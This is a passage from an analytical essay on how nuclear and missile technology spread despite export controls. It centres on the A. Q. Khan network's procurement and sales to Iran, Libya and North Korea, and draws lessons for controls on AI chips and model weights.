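# Nuclear and missile technology that spread despite controls, and what it implies for AI chips and models

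## Dual-use technology, export controls and the ways around them

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or knowledge leave a country. Governments have used them since the 1940s to keep nuclear and missile technology from particular states, and since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips out of China. Pakistan, Iraq, Libya and North Korea still acquired foreign nuclear or missile equipment that Western governments were trying to withhold, whether by stealing it, using middlemen or getting it from friendly states. A simple inference is that AI technology will also reach those it is meant to be kept from.

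Proliferation is the spread of weapons, or of the means to make them, to states or groups that did not have them before. Most of the trouble in preventing it comes from dual-use technology, meaning goods, software or knowledge with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 730*, which opens the main US export regulations, similarly counts an item as dual-use if it has civil applications as well as military, terrorist or mass-destruction ones. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of such items. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* gives machine tools and lasers as examples. Factories everywhere need lathes, so a government can hardly ban their export as it can with warheads. It has to judge the buyers instead, and they can lie.

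The gas centrifuge, which is central to the history of nuclear proliferation, is a fast-spinning cylinder that enriches uranium. Less than one per cent of natural uranium consists of the lighter atoms that sustain a chain reaction. Spinning the uranium as a gas pushes the heavier atoms towards the wall and leaves the gas near the middle slightly richer in the lighter ones. One machine achieves little, so enrichment plants connect thousands of them. The same machines can raise the share of lighter atoms to a few per cent for power station fuel or to about 90 per cent for a bomb.

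A ballistic missile fires its rocket engines for the first few minutes and then coasts along an arc to its target. Rockets that launch satellites work nearly the same way, so missile controls cover them too.

An AI chip is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. Developers link thousands of them in data centres. Some chips are far more powerful than others, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single H100 chip from the US company Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) calculates this from the number of 8-bit operations a chip performs per second. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. They fit in a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. A thief can copy the weights without removing the original or shipping anything across a border.

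### Diversion and other routes

Diversion is the shift of a controlled item from its declared buyer, place or use to a forbidden one, even if the item itself never moves. The Small Arms Survey's *End-User Certification* (2008), written about guns, applies the word both to weapons that reach unauthorised users and to weapons that the authorised user employs in breach of promises made before export. India's 1974 nuclear test fits the second case. According to the Arms Control Association, India carried out the explosion using imports it had obtained for supposedly peaceful purposes.

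Technology also spreads without anyone deceiving a licensing office. Spies who copy centrifuge drawings and hackers who copy model weights steal the technology and never apply for a licence. In a licensed sale, the supplier's government reviews and approves the deal, though it may later regret doing so. Governments also transfer technology directly to allies and paying customers. Or a country can develop a technology independently, using its own engineers and the open literature. Real programmes mix these routes. The Khan network, the supply ring around the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, used stolen designs as well as diverted parts.

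The lesson for export controls depends on how a country got the technology. If another government openly helped a state build missiles, we can learn something from the case about the supplier's intentions, but little about whether a determined licensing office can stop a smuggler.

Some cases are hard to classify because the law changes. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres were generally acting within US rules, so it left such use out of its count of smuggled chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

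### The treaty, the supplier groups and the chip rules

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970. States that join it without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. These inspections and the accounting behind them are called safeguards. The treaty also requires exporters to insist on safeguards when they sell nuclear equipment, but it does not list the equipment in detail. A committee of suppliers drew up the first list after 1971.

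India's test persuaded the main suppliers that they needed stronger controls. By its own account, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) dates from 1975 and published its first guidelines in 1978. These list items designed specially for nuclear use, and selling any of them "triggers" safeguards in the buyer's country. Although Iraq belonged to the NPT, it ran a secret weapons programme by buying unlisted dual-use items and using them to build listed ones. To close this gap, the group added a dual-use list in 1992. In 2004 it added a catch-all control, which lets a government stop the sale of an unlisted item that may be meant for a forbidden programme.

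The NSG has 48 participating governments. It cannot refuse an export, since each government decides under its own law. The governments share common control lists and routinely tell one another about refusals, so that a buyer turned away by one supplier does not simply get the same item from another.

Seven industrial powers formed a similar arrangement for missiles, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Its strictest category covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, along with their main subsystems. Members should refuse these exports by default, whatever the stated purpose, and the guidelines prohibit the sale of factories for making them. Shorter-range systems fall outside that category, as do most components, which members license case by case. In 2003, members agreed to adopt catch-all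 controls. The regime is an informal understanding with no means of verifying compliance.

Computers came under an older body, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, date it from 1949, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Wassenaar Arrangement* gives 1950. CoCom had 17 members when it closed on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started work in 1996 with 33 founding members, including Russia, and covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. It is looser than CoCom. The Arms Control Association points out that it has no target bloc and its members have no veto.

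The United States is the main source of controls on AI chips. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of all chips above certain technical limits, and it tightened those limits a year later. According to Epoch AI, in April 2025 it extended the licence requirement to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier rules, then relented in July. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* records that in the meantime the government abandoned a broader rule on AI chip exports two days before it was to take effect. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved Nvidia's more powerful H200 from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. Because a chip's legal status can change within months, any count of "smuggled" chips has to apply the rules in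 force when each chip was exported.

### Licences, certificates and checks

Only a relatively small percentage of the exports covered by US Bureau of Industry and Security regulations require a licence application, according to the bureau. An export can need a licence because of the combination of item and country, the buyer, or the intended use. Nearly everything bound for an embargoed country such as Cuba needs one. A licence usually permits one transaction. It names the goods, the users and any intermediaries, the destinations, the quantities and the value, as the National Law Review explains. US rules still apply after the first sale, so a buyer in Singapore may need American permission to send a US-made machine on to a third country.

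Exporters often submit an end-user certificate with an export licence application. At a minimum, the certificate identifies the goods, the destination country and the end user (Bromley and Griffiths, *End-User Certificates*, 2010). It may also include promises about use and resale. A ministry that buys arms issues its own certificate. A private company can also write one, but the exporting government may then ask for a supporting document from the company's government, such as an import licence.

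A licensing officer has to check both that such a document is not forged and that its contents are true. Domit, Stohl and colleagues (2025), in *The Arms Trade Treaty*, call the first check "authentication" and the second "verification". A corrupt official can supply a genuine document with false contents, which would pass authentication. Many documents would also fail a careful reading. Domit and colleagues cite an analysis of 75 documents linked to diverted conventional weapons, in which only 35 clearly named an exporting company and 14 gave the exporter's full details. Because every document came from a transfer that ended in diversion, the sample cannot show how common bad paperwork is in ordinary trade, but it does show what some licensing offices let through. Sweden is unusually careful. It prints its own certificates on banknote paper and has the signed copy returned through its embassy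 in the buyer's country.

Officials can visit the end user of a controlled item after delivery, and sometimes before a licence is issued. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes these end-use checks. A specialist searches shipping and licence records for risky transactions and notifies the foreign government or the company of the visit. An officer then goes to the site, looks for the item and recommends a rating. "Favourable" means the user is complying, "unfavourable" means there are signs of diversion or another violation, and "unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the firm would not cooperate or could not be found.

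In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, officers carried out 676 checks that related mainly to Russia and Belarus. They rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. These figures don't give a reliable diversion rate, because specialists were looking for suspicious shipments, which raises the share of bad results, while a well-hidden diversion is either rated favourable or never checked. Officers check less than one per cent of exported items a year. The auditors also found that supporting records were missing from the bureau's system for 111 of the 157 checks they reviewed in detail, so a supervisor may have little evidence to examine even for a favourable rating.

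### One invented shipment

Suppose a weapons laboratory in an embargoed country wants a computer-controlled machine tool that car-parts makers use but that can also shape centrifuge components. It cannot order one in its own name, so a middleman registers a trading company in a third country with busy ports and quick registration. This front company buys the tool on behalf of the hidden customer.

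The front company writes to a manufacturer abroad, says it is equipping a local car-parts plant and encloses an end-user certificate to that effect. The signature may be forged, or it may be a bribed official's. The manufacturer applies for a licence. The licensing officer doesn't find the company on the watch lists, because it is only four months old. With two hundred other applications waiting, the officer approves the licence without asking why a trading firm with no factory needs such a precise tool.

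The machine travels legally by sea to the third country, where a freight agent relabels the crates as pump parts and books them onward to the laboratory. Sending goods through an intermediate country is called transshipment, and it is usually innocent. This shipment is diversion because its real destination is hidden. If an inspector visits the address on the licence a year later, they will find a rented mailbox and record the check as unverified.

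The audit by the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General describes a shipment whose reported final recipient, supposedly a Hong Kong company, did not respond to the request for a check and had no premises there. The inspecting officer recommended adding the company to a public list of unverified parties, but nobody at the bureau put the name forward.

Smugglers do not always need a third country. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union obtained restricted machine-tool controls directly from Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway. Galeev and Sastry report that Norway's trade ministry listed the items as spare parts for a civilian facility and that Japan's registered them as older models outside the CoCom lists. US prosecutors allege a less direct route for AI servers. According to an indictment that Epoch AI summarises, a pass-through company ordered far more servers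 than it could store or use, and brokers sent most of them on to China.

### What a leak can prove

The laboratory now has its machine, so the control has failed in at least one sense. Inferring new leaks from old ones on the basis of that failure alone conflates three questions that need different evidence.

A single conviction, or one serial number found in the wrong building, is enough to show that controlled items leaked. Establishing how many leaked is much harder, because successful smugglers leave few records, but the quantity often matters more. Ten centrifuges are enough for a research project, and several thousand are enough for a bomb programme. Similarly, a few dozen AI chips will equip a university group, while training a leading model takes tens of thousands. Model weights are an exception because one stolen copy is as useful as a hundred, though running the model for many users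 still takes chips.

Obtaining controlled technology does not guarantee the capability that the controls were meant to deny. Soviet agencies got hold of many Western computers, but Galeev and Sastry describe ministries, a truck factory and the state tourist company bidding against one another for the same IBM machine, which wasted much of the effort. By their account, the Toshiba–Kongsberg equipment did make Soviet submarines quieter, as Moscow wanted. The number of items leaked is therefore not enough to judge how much a leak mattered.

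The answer also depends on what the controls were for. If they were meant to deny the buyer the capability altogether, one sufficient leak defeats them. If they were meant to delay the buyer, they can leak for years and still succeed, provided the buyer arrives later, pays more or ends up with fewer and worse machines than it would have had under free trade. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* credits the MTCR with "slowing or stopping" missile programmes, which are different achievements. Delay is a more modest aim but harder to measure, because nobody can observe how fast a programme would have moved without controls. The value of a delay also depends on what happens during it. In five years a government may fall or a treaty may take hold, or the buyer may simply wait.

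Purchased equipment can disappoint its buyer partly because using it takes tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and cannot get from drawings and manuals. A laboratory with perfect centrifuge plans may still break rotor after rotor. Galeev and Sastry count the lack of contact with American computer engineers among the Soviet Union's severe handicaps, and treat two engineers who did bring such skill, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, as rare exceptions. They add that China has recruited specialists from leading foreign chip firms, so this barrier may be lower for chips now than it was for computers then.

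Controls also work better at a chokepoint, a production step that few suppliers can perform and everyone downstream depends on. When the Nuclear Suppliers Group considers a dual-use item for its list, it discusses the number of possible suppliers, among other factors, and an item that fifty countries make is a poor candidate. Advanced AI chips are better candidates because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them. However, the firm at the chokepoint still has to know who its customers really are. Galeev and Sastry write that TSMC may already have made millions of restricted AI chips for the Chinese company Huawei.

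## The Khan network: evidence from inspectors, police and trials

The Khan network began by buying centrifuge equipment in Europe for Pakistan, and later sold the same kind of equipment to other states. The case left unusually many records because the network's biggest customer, Libya, gave up its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003 and let IAEA inspectors examine it. Police in several countries soon questioned the middlemen. The findings of the inspectors and police make it possible to compare what a buyer ordered, what it received and what it managed to run.

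### From Almelo to Kahuta

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had studied in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven, took a job in May 1972 at FDO, a Dutch engineering firm. FDO worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco, a European consortium that enriches uranium with centrifuges. According to Laufer's *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week and went back many times, with his employers' permission but without clearance. In late 1974 the Dutch partner had him translate papers on two more advanced German centrifuges, which gave him 16 days of unsupervised access to them (Laufer, 2005).

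By then he had already offered to work for Pakistan, writing to Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto in September 1974, four months after India's nuclear test. Dutch intelligence officers had begun watching Khan soon after he joined FDO, because he kept asking about technical matters outside his own projects. FDO moved him off enrichment work in October 1975. Two months later he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials.

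Laufer considers the contacts more important than the designs. Pakistan had begun buying from Urenco's suppliers that August, when a physicist at its embassy in Belgium approached a Dutch company for equipment to control centrifuge motors, and its purchases accelerated over the following years. In 1976 Bhutto gave Khan his own laboratory, later named Khan Research Laboratories. Its plant at Kahuta first enriched uranium in April 1978, and by the mid-1980s Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. Stolen designs and foreign purchases led, in about ten years, to the capability that supplier governments wanted to deny Pakistan.

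Fitzpatrick (2007), who had just edited a long study of the network for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London, describes the buyers' methods in *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks*. Pakistan's agents often paid up to 50 per cent above the market price and sent goods home in diplomatic bags. They hid a critical item in a long list of useless ones, or sent two or three buyers after the same product so that one refusal would not stop the purchase. When European governments tightened their controls in the late 1970s, Pakistan switched from buying complete units to buying separate components and unfinished pieces, which the controls did not necessarily cover. It also built factories to make as much as possible itself.

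Peter Griffin, a British engineer who supplied Khan for 25 years, boasted that his shipments complied with the controls in force at the time. If so, the rules did not cover what he was sending, and a more diligent licensing officer could not have stopped it.

### From buying to selling

Pakistan deployed large numbers of P-1 centrifuges and then of the faster P-2, which left Khan with surplus P-1 parts in the mid-1980s. Laufer also relays reports that Khan began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed. Western intelligence services apparently went on believing that he was buying only for his own country. Albright and Hinderstein (2005), in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, attribute his move into supplying other countries to money, pan-Islamism, hostility to Western controls and a wish to find more business for his foreign partners.

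Iran was the first major customer. Iranian officials later told the IAEA that Iran decided in the mid-1980s to buy enrichment technology on the black market, after failing to get most of the nuclear technology it wanted openly. Its prime minister endorsed the purchase in March 1987. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2007), Iran maintains that the network delivered only drawings and some components of two disassembled centrifuges in 1987. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) records that Iran received a second set of P-1 centrifuge drawings and components for 500 machines between 1994 and 1996.

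B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, met Khan while selling air conditioners to his laboratory and became the chief organiser of the network's sales. He told Malaysian investigators that in 1994 or 1995 he sent two containers of used centrifuge units from Pakistan to Iran through Dubai. The Iranian buyer paid about $3 million in cash, carried in two briefcases, according to the Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004). The components Iran bought were so poor that the network compensated Iran with a full set of P-2 drawings in 1996.

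Khan approached Iraq in late 1990, shortly after it seized Kuwait and came under a UN embargo. An Iraqi memo that inspectors found in 1995 describes an offer of a bomb design and help with enrichment. Materials from Europe would pass through a company Khan owned in Dubai. The Iraqis suspected a sting because Pakistan was an American ally, and they asked for a sample. They told the inspectors they never received anything. Investigators could not establish whether the memo was authentic.

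The evidence on North Korea is even thinner. Khan went there at least 13 times, and his laboratory was developing a missile with North Korean help. Many therefore suspect that he traded centrifuge technology for that help. In 2001 American satellites saw missile components being loaded onto a Pakistani cargo plane outside Pyongyang, but no hard evidence established what Pakistan had given in return. Albright and Hinderstein nevertheless find strong signs that North Korea received at least centrifuge designs, a few sample machines and lists of suppliers. Fitzpatrick blames these transfers for the collapse of an agreement between the United States and North Korea, after which the North resumed its separate plutonium programme and tested a weapon. If he is right, the collapse of the agreement was the worst damage the transfers did, whether or not the centrifuges worked.

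### The Libyan order

Khan first offered centrifuge technology to Libya in January 1984. The official who met him thought the project required more money and skill than Libya had, and declined. In 1991, after a second round of talks, Libya bought P-1 drawings and some components, which it considered poor value. A UN embargo in 1992 held up the rest of the order, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. The network found another buyer in Iran. The IAEA later established that Libya had originally ordered most of what the network delivered to Iran between 1994 and 1996.

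Libya returned to the network in 1995. In 1997 it received 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges and components for another 200, and in September 2000 it received two sample P-2 machines, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), which labels the Libyan versions L-1 and L-2. Libya then ordered 5,000 P-2 machines and later raised the order to 10,000, with all the supporting equipment. Albright and Hinderstein calculate that a plant of this size could have made enough highly enriched uranium for roughly ten weapons a year.

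They also supply the best-known figure about the network, an estimate that Libya's order would require about a million parts. The estimate multiplies 10,000 centrifuges by the roughly 100 different components in each. The network had delivered only some of the parts when the deal collapsed. The size of the order has support beyond Libya's own account. In August 2004 the IAEA reported, in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004), that investigations with several governments had confirmed the network's role in producing and shipping parts for 10,000 machines.

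No single workshop could have filled such an order, and a factory making only a few kinds of part was less likely to work out what they were for. The IAEA lists 13 countries where companies or individuals made or shipped equipment for Libya: Germany, Italy, Japan, Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Korea, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Albright and Hinderstein and the IAEA describe very different outcomes for the main pieces of the order.

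| Part of the order | Where it came from | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary aluminium parts | SCOPE, Malaysia | Four shipments to Dubai; some seized on the way to Libya |
| Motors, power supplies and magnets | Workshops in Turkey, using some European subcomponents | Some reached Libya even after the seizure |
| Equipment for feeding and withdrawing uranium gas | Tradefin, South Africa | Apparently never sent |
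| Rotors, the part that spins | Tradefin tried to make them and failed | None delivered |
| A machine shop for making further parts | Equipment mostly from or through Spain and Italy | Delivered from late 2001 |
| Uranium gas | Origin unconfirmed | About 2 tonnes delivered, after talks about 20 |

The workshops usually imported their materials and machine tools, made the parts and sent them to Dubai under false end-user certificates. Middlemen there repackaged the goods and shipped them to Libya. Dubai's free zone had few meaningful controls, and most of the items later found in Libya had passed through it, some more than once. South Africa and Turkey were more useful to the network because they belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. As Albright and Hinderstein point out, companies there could buy from other member countries with essentially no checks on the end use.

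Forgers also altered genuine paperwork. Fitzpatrick found in court documents that two members of the network in South Africa took an innocent local company's earlier orders, changed the equipment listed and used them to buy flow meters and other items in Germany for Pakistan's enrichment plants. A licensing officer who checked would have found that the company existed and had ordered from Germany before.

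### A factory near Kuala Lumpur

SCOPE, short for Scomi Precision Engineering, was a machining company in Shah Alam with about 30 permanent staff. Tahir had first planned to make the parts in Turkey, but in 2001 he offered the work to SCOPE, whose staff believed they were making components for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. He also placed Urs Tinner, a Swiss citizen, in the factory as a technical consultant. Tinner's father, Friedrich, had allegedly dealt with Khan since the 1980s.

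Tinner set up imported machine tools and recommended buying 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German firm. The grades he chose were not on any control list. According to the police, he collected his drawings as soon as each component was finished and erased the copies on the factory's computer, saying he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he reportedly took the computer's hard disk and his personnel file.

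The factory made 14 kinds of component and sent them to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. Malaysian nuclear experts who later examined photographs of the components could not positively identify them as centrifuge parts. The country's licensing board said the parts "could easily be fitted into many industrial or home components". Malaysian law did not control them. Even if it had contained a catch-all rule, an official would have needed a reason to suspect the buyer, and there was none in the parts alone.

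Albright and Hinderstein estimate that SCOPE made 15 per cent of the components destined for Libya. If the total was a million, SCOPE's share would be 150,000 parts, but Laufer puts its whole contract at 25,000. The estimate may refer to the kinds of part, since SCOPE made 14 of about 100. The sources also disagree about the price, which Laufer gives as 13 million dollars and the police as 13 million ringgit, then worth about a quarter as much.

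The police concluded that SCOPE's managers did not know what they were making, and Albright and Hinderstein agree that the owners seemed unaware. The finding still warrants some caution because the biggest shareholder in SCOPE's parent company was the son of Malaysia's prime minister, according to AFP's *PM vows 'no favours' probe into son's alleged Libyan nuclear link* (2004). The prime minister told the police to investigate "without fear or favour", but in their press release the police spent several paragraphs arguing that Malaysia broke no rules and that European governments should examine their own citizens.

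### The seizure of the BBC China

On 4 October 2003 authorities searched the BBC China, a German-owned ship, in the Italian port of Taranto and confiscated five containers bound for Libya. Wooden boxes inside carried SCOPE's logo. The police list nine kinds of aluminium part from the ship, totalling 25,442 pieces. This is about 2.5 per cent of a million, though nobody knows how much of the full order had been made by then.

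The United States and its allies missed many Turkish-made centrifuge parts on the same ship, according to Albright and Hinderstein. Tahir told the police that a Turkish supplier's consignment for the machine shop had gone through on the same voyage. He said that two weeks later he arranged another shipment through Dubai, of electrical cabinets and voltage regulators, which reached Libya without trouble. A container of P-2 components from the BBC China arrived in Libya as late as March 2004. Libya, which had renounced its programme three months earlier, reported the delivery itself, according to an earlier IAEA report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (May 2004).

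The searchers had good information about one supplier and evidently much less about the others. If Libya had kept its programme, the Turkish parts would have stayed there. The celebrated interception is therefore weak evidence of what share of the network's traffic governments were catching, and no investigator has produced a reliable figure.

### What Libya could run, and what Iran built

Libya had very little working equipment when it gave up its nuclear weapons program. It had tested single P-1 centrifuges successfully and had begun installing three cascades, or groups of linked centrifuges, of 9, 19 and 64 machines. None was complete in April 2002, when Libya moved the equipment for security reasons. Libya told the IAEA that it had never put uranium into any of them.

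Components for Libya's P-2 centrifuge order had been arriving in large quantities since December 2002, but the inspectors found them in unopened boxes in January 2004, and none of the rotating parts had come. Libya also owned a plant for converting uranium ore into other compounds, which it had bought from a Japanese company in the 1980s. The plant had arrived without instructions for assembly or operation, could not make the gas that centrifuges need, and never processed any uranium.

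In late 2001 or early 2002, Khan's network gave Libya documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon. Libya said it had not acted on them or checked whether they were credible. The IAEA called this surprising, given the effort Libya was putting into enrichment, but found no sign of weapons work. It concluded that Libya could not have designed or made a weapon's components.

Albright and Hinderstein thought Libya could have assembled its centrifuge plant in four or five years if the network had stayed hidden. The network had promised continuing technical help, and the machine shop might eventually have made the missing parts. However, Tradefin had already tried and failed to make the rotors, and Libya's engineers said their training abroad had not covered assembling or operating centrifuges. The forecast depends on someone solving both problems, and it can't be tested because Libya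 stopped the project.

Iran bought far fewer centrifuges but got much further. By November 2007 it had installed 2,952 machines at Natanz, in 18 cascades of 164, and had fed uranium into every cascade. The highest enrichment the IAEA had measured there was 4 per cent, a level suited to power stations, and the plant was processing less gas than expected from its design. Even so, Iran was running almost six times as many machines as it had bought components for in the 1990s.

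Iran had treated its purchases as models to learn from. Work began in 1988, and only three researchers worked on the project for the first five years. In the late 1990s, Iran was still struggling to make components and reliable P-1 machines. Its engineers were sending technical questions to the network, and a university in Tehran began further studies. Successful tests followed at the end of the decade. By then Iran was buying special metals abroad and making components in its own workshops, most of which were owned by military industrial organisations. It also built its own plant for making uranium gas, using designs it had kept from a cancelled contract with a foreign supplier. The plant had produced about 266 tonnes by November 2007, compared with the two tonnes that Libya had managed to buy.

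Controls slowed some of this work. A private contractor developing a version of the P-2 for Iran obtained 150 magnets and tried to buy tens of thousands more, but the suppliers cancelled the orders. But overall, Iran depended less and less on outsiders, while nearly all of Libya's technology came from abroad. Earlier, a foreign expert had worked with Libya's technicians from the early 1980s until 1992 without producing a working centrifuge.

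Libya had less time to succeed than Iran. It stopped only three years after placing its large order, whereas Iran had two decades between its first drawings and the cascades of 2007. Libya would still have looked much more dangerous than Iran to anyone who judged by its orders alone. Khan was also not Iran's only source. Fitzpatrick (2007), in *Nuclear Black Markets*, his testimony to the US Congress, describes an Iranian procurement operation at least as large as Khan's. Albright and Hinderstein still judge it unlikely that Iran could have developed centrifuge enrichment without the network's help. Two cases are too few to show how much such help is worth in general, but R. Scott Kemp's study of centrifuge programmes examines that question across more cases.

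### How inspectors tested Libya's account

To check Libya's statements, IAEA inspectors compared them with shipping and payment records, interviewed members of the network and took dust samples from equipment. Some samples contained particles of enriched uranium, although Libya claimed never to have enriched any. Libya said the particles had arrived on second-hand equipment. In May 2005 Pakistan sent the agency centrifuge components for comparison, and the analysis supported Libya's explanation.

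Interviews with people in the Khan network revealed dealings that Libya had left out of its own account. Libya had promised full disclosure, but its first timeline, from December 2003, did not mention the 1984 meetings with Khan, its main supplier, or the 1991 deal. Inspectors learned of these early contacts from the interviews in 2007, and only then did Libya describe them.

The IAEA's wording shows how confident it is in a statement. It calls a statement "consistent" with its findings when the available information supports it, and "not inconsistent" when there is too little information to confirm it but no credible information against it. The IAEA called Libya's account of the P-2 deliveries "consistent" and its account of the 1980s "not inconsistent." The agency wrote that it was "practically impossible" to prove or disprove Libya's claim that it had never possessed any other weapon designs.

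This kind of evidence is strong on the network's routes and methods and on each middleman's role. It is weaker where it depends on one man's word, as much of the Malaysian account depends on Tahir's. It also cannot identify customers whom nobody named. Albright and Hinderstein raised the possibility that workshops had made enrichment parts that never reached Libya and had gone to an unknown buyer. Investigators learned of this network through intelligence agents who had penetrated it and a customer who confessed. A network with neither would be missing from the record, so the Khan case cannot show how many others there were.

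### How much Pakistan's governments knew

On 4 February 2004, Khan confessed in English on Pakistani television and said he had initiated the transfers himself. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him soon afterwards and kept him under house arrest. Pakistan's government has maintained that he acted independently and without its knowledge. Albright and Hinderstein report that many experts suspected the confession was meant to spare the state embarrassment.

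The best reasons to doubt the official account concern North Korea. Military personnel from Khan's laboratory travelled there with him, and programmes under the defence ministry were exempt from normal export controls. Khan has said that Jehangir Karamat, a former army chief, knew of a deal to exchange enrichment help for missile technology, but Karamat denies it. Pakistan's government also published an advertisement in 1999 explaining how to apply to export nuclear equipment, including gas centrifuges.

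Musharraf's statements are hard to reconcile. He has admitted that suspicions of proliferation were a critical factor in removing Khan from the laboratory in March 2001. Yet *Iran-Pakistan Atomic Link Seen*, in the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that in November 2003 he said a reported visit by Khan to Iran was to buy short-range missiles. He may have had no proof at the time, but by his own account he had suspected Khan for more than two years.

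Fitzpatrick thinks the Pakistani state's involvement varied from deal to deal. The state authorised and paid for Khan's purchases for Pakistan's own programme, although he had great freedom in making them. The sales to Libya were almost entirely private business beyond the state's control, and the offer to Iraq also looks private, though the evidence is slight. This account is more plausible than one in which a rogue scientist deceived everyone, or one in which a single government plan lasted through several changes of leadership. It remains an outside judgement, because Pakistan would not let the IAEA question Khan in person and accepted only written questions for him.

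When Pakistani officials knew of a transfer and let it happen, better European licensing could have interfered only with the network's purchases. The Libyan order is a better test of controls on private traders than those transfers are.

### Why the network lasted

Foreign governments had warnings about Khan from the start. Mian (2007), in *A review of Nuclear Black Markets*, recalls that the Washington Post named him in 1979 and reported that he had left Almelo with lists of subcontractors and probably blueprints. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, American intelligence officials wanted to keep monitoring him, so they twice persuaded the Dutch authorities not to arrest him.

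The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 after learning about the plant at Kahuta. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Pakistan became an essential partner in opposing the invasion, and Washington imposed no meaningful sanctions. By the early 1990s Western agencies suspected that Pakistan was helping Iran, and in 1995 inspectors found the Iraqi memo, but neither the suspicion nor the memo led to much action. Albright and Hinderstein argue that the United States too often put other priorities ahead of exposing Khan. They saw the same pattern in 2005, when Washington wanted Pakistan's help in hunting al-Qaeda.

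Pakistani leaders made inaction easier by denying the transfers and blocking investigations. Analysts also misread some of what they saw, because a man known to buy centrifuge parts for Pakistan could order extra parts for his own customers without revealing it. In some countries the network broke no law. The UN Security Council addressed that gap in April 2004 by requiring all states to adopt export controls, one of several reforms that followed the network's exposure.

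Watching a smuggling ring before acting against it can make sense, because an early arrest warns everyone else. American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network by 2000, and its information led to the seizure of 2003. But the delay gave the network time to supply Libya, which received most of its uranium gas, the weapon documents and the first large deliveries of P-2 components after 2000. It is unclear how much of this Western agencies knew at the time. In early 2004 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told Musharraf that Washington would go public with its information within weeks. Khan was soon in custody, which suggests that pressure could have worked earlier if the United States had been willing to apply it.

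### The prosecutions

The first conviction in the case came in 1983, when a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison for espionage. He won an appeal in 1985 because he had never received a proper summons. Dutch prosecutors dropped the matter, since they could not serve a summons on him in Pakistan or recover the documents he had taken.

After 2003, police in several countries arrested Khan's partners. South Africa detained Johan Meyer of Tradefin in September 2004. He admitted knowing that his equipment was for an enrichment plant, and his testimony led to the arrest of others, including the German businessman Gerhard Wisser. German prosecutors arrested Urs Tinner that October. In November Switzerland detained Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer suspected of trying to obtain centrifuge parts for Libya from South Africa. Malaysia detained Tahir, but by early 2005 it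 had neither announced charges nor let the IAEA see him. By 2008 SCOPE had closed, and a Malaysian official would not say whether investigators had found Tahir innocent, according to the Taipei Times (2008).

By June 2007, Fitzpatrick told Congress, about 40 people had been publicly identified as Khan's associates, but only a handful were in prison. Pakistan had prosecuted nobody. Courts elsewhere had imposed fairly light sentences, partly because most countries did not treat export violations as serious crimes. Prosecutors also struggled to turn intelligence into admissible evidence. Albright and Hinderstein report suspicions that publicity about the BBC China alerted members of the network, who then destroyed records.

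Investigators told Fitzpatrick's institute they were confident that none of the known associates was still in the business, but they were less sure about those who had escaped attention. They also could not be sure of recovering the designs. Libya handed over two compact disks with complete sets of P-1 and P-2 drawings, and the IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including some on weapon design, was in electronic form. Albright and Hinderstein warned that such files are easy to copy and hide, and that another network could start from them.

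## Missile transfers: evidence from sales, seizures and wreckage

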